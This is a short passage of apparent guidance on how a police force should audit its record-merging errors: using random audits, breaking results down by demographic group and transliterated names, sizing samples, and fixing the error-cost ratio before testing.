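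The force should also count how many merges its staff later overturn, but a low number can mean that they are missing errors. Suppose analysts undo 40 of 10,000 merges in a year, or 0.4%, while the random audit finds that 2% are wrong. About 200 merges are then wrong, and analysts have caught only one in five of them during ordinary work.

Overall results can hide higher error rates for some groups. The force should report false and missed merges separately by sex and ethnicity, and for names transliterated from other alphabets. This requires more test pairs from smaller groups. With 400 false pairs from each of two groups, the force could reliably detect a difference if reviewers accepted 20% in one group and 10% in the other, but not if they accepted 13% and 10%.

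Before the test begins, the force should state how many missed merges it considers as bad as one false merge. If it waited until it had seen the results, it could choose whichever ratio made its current practice look best.
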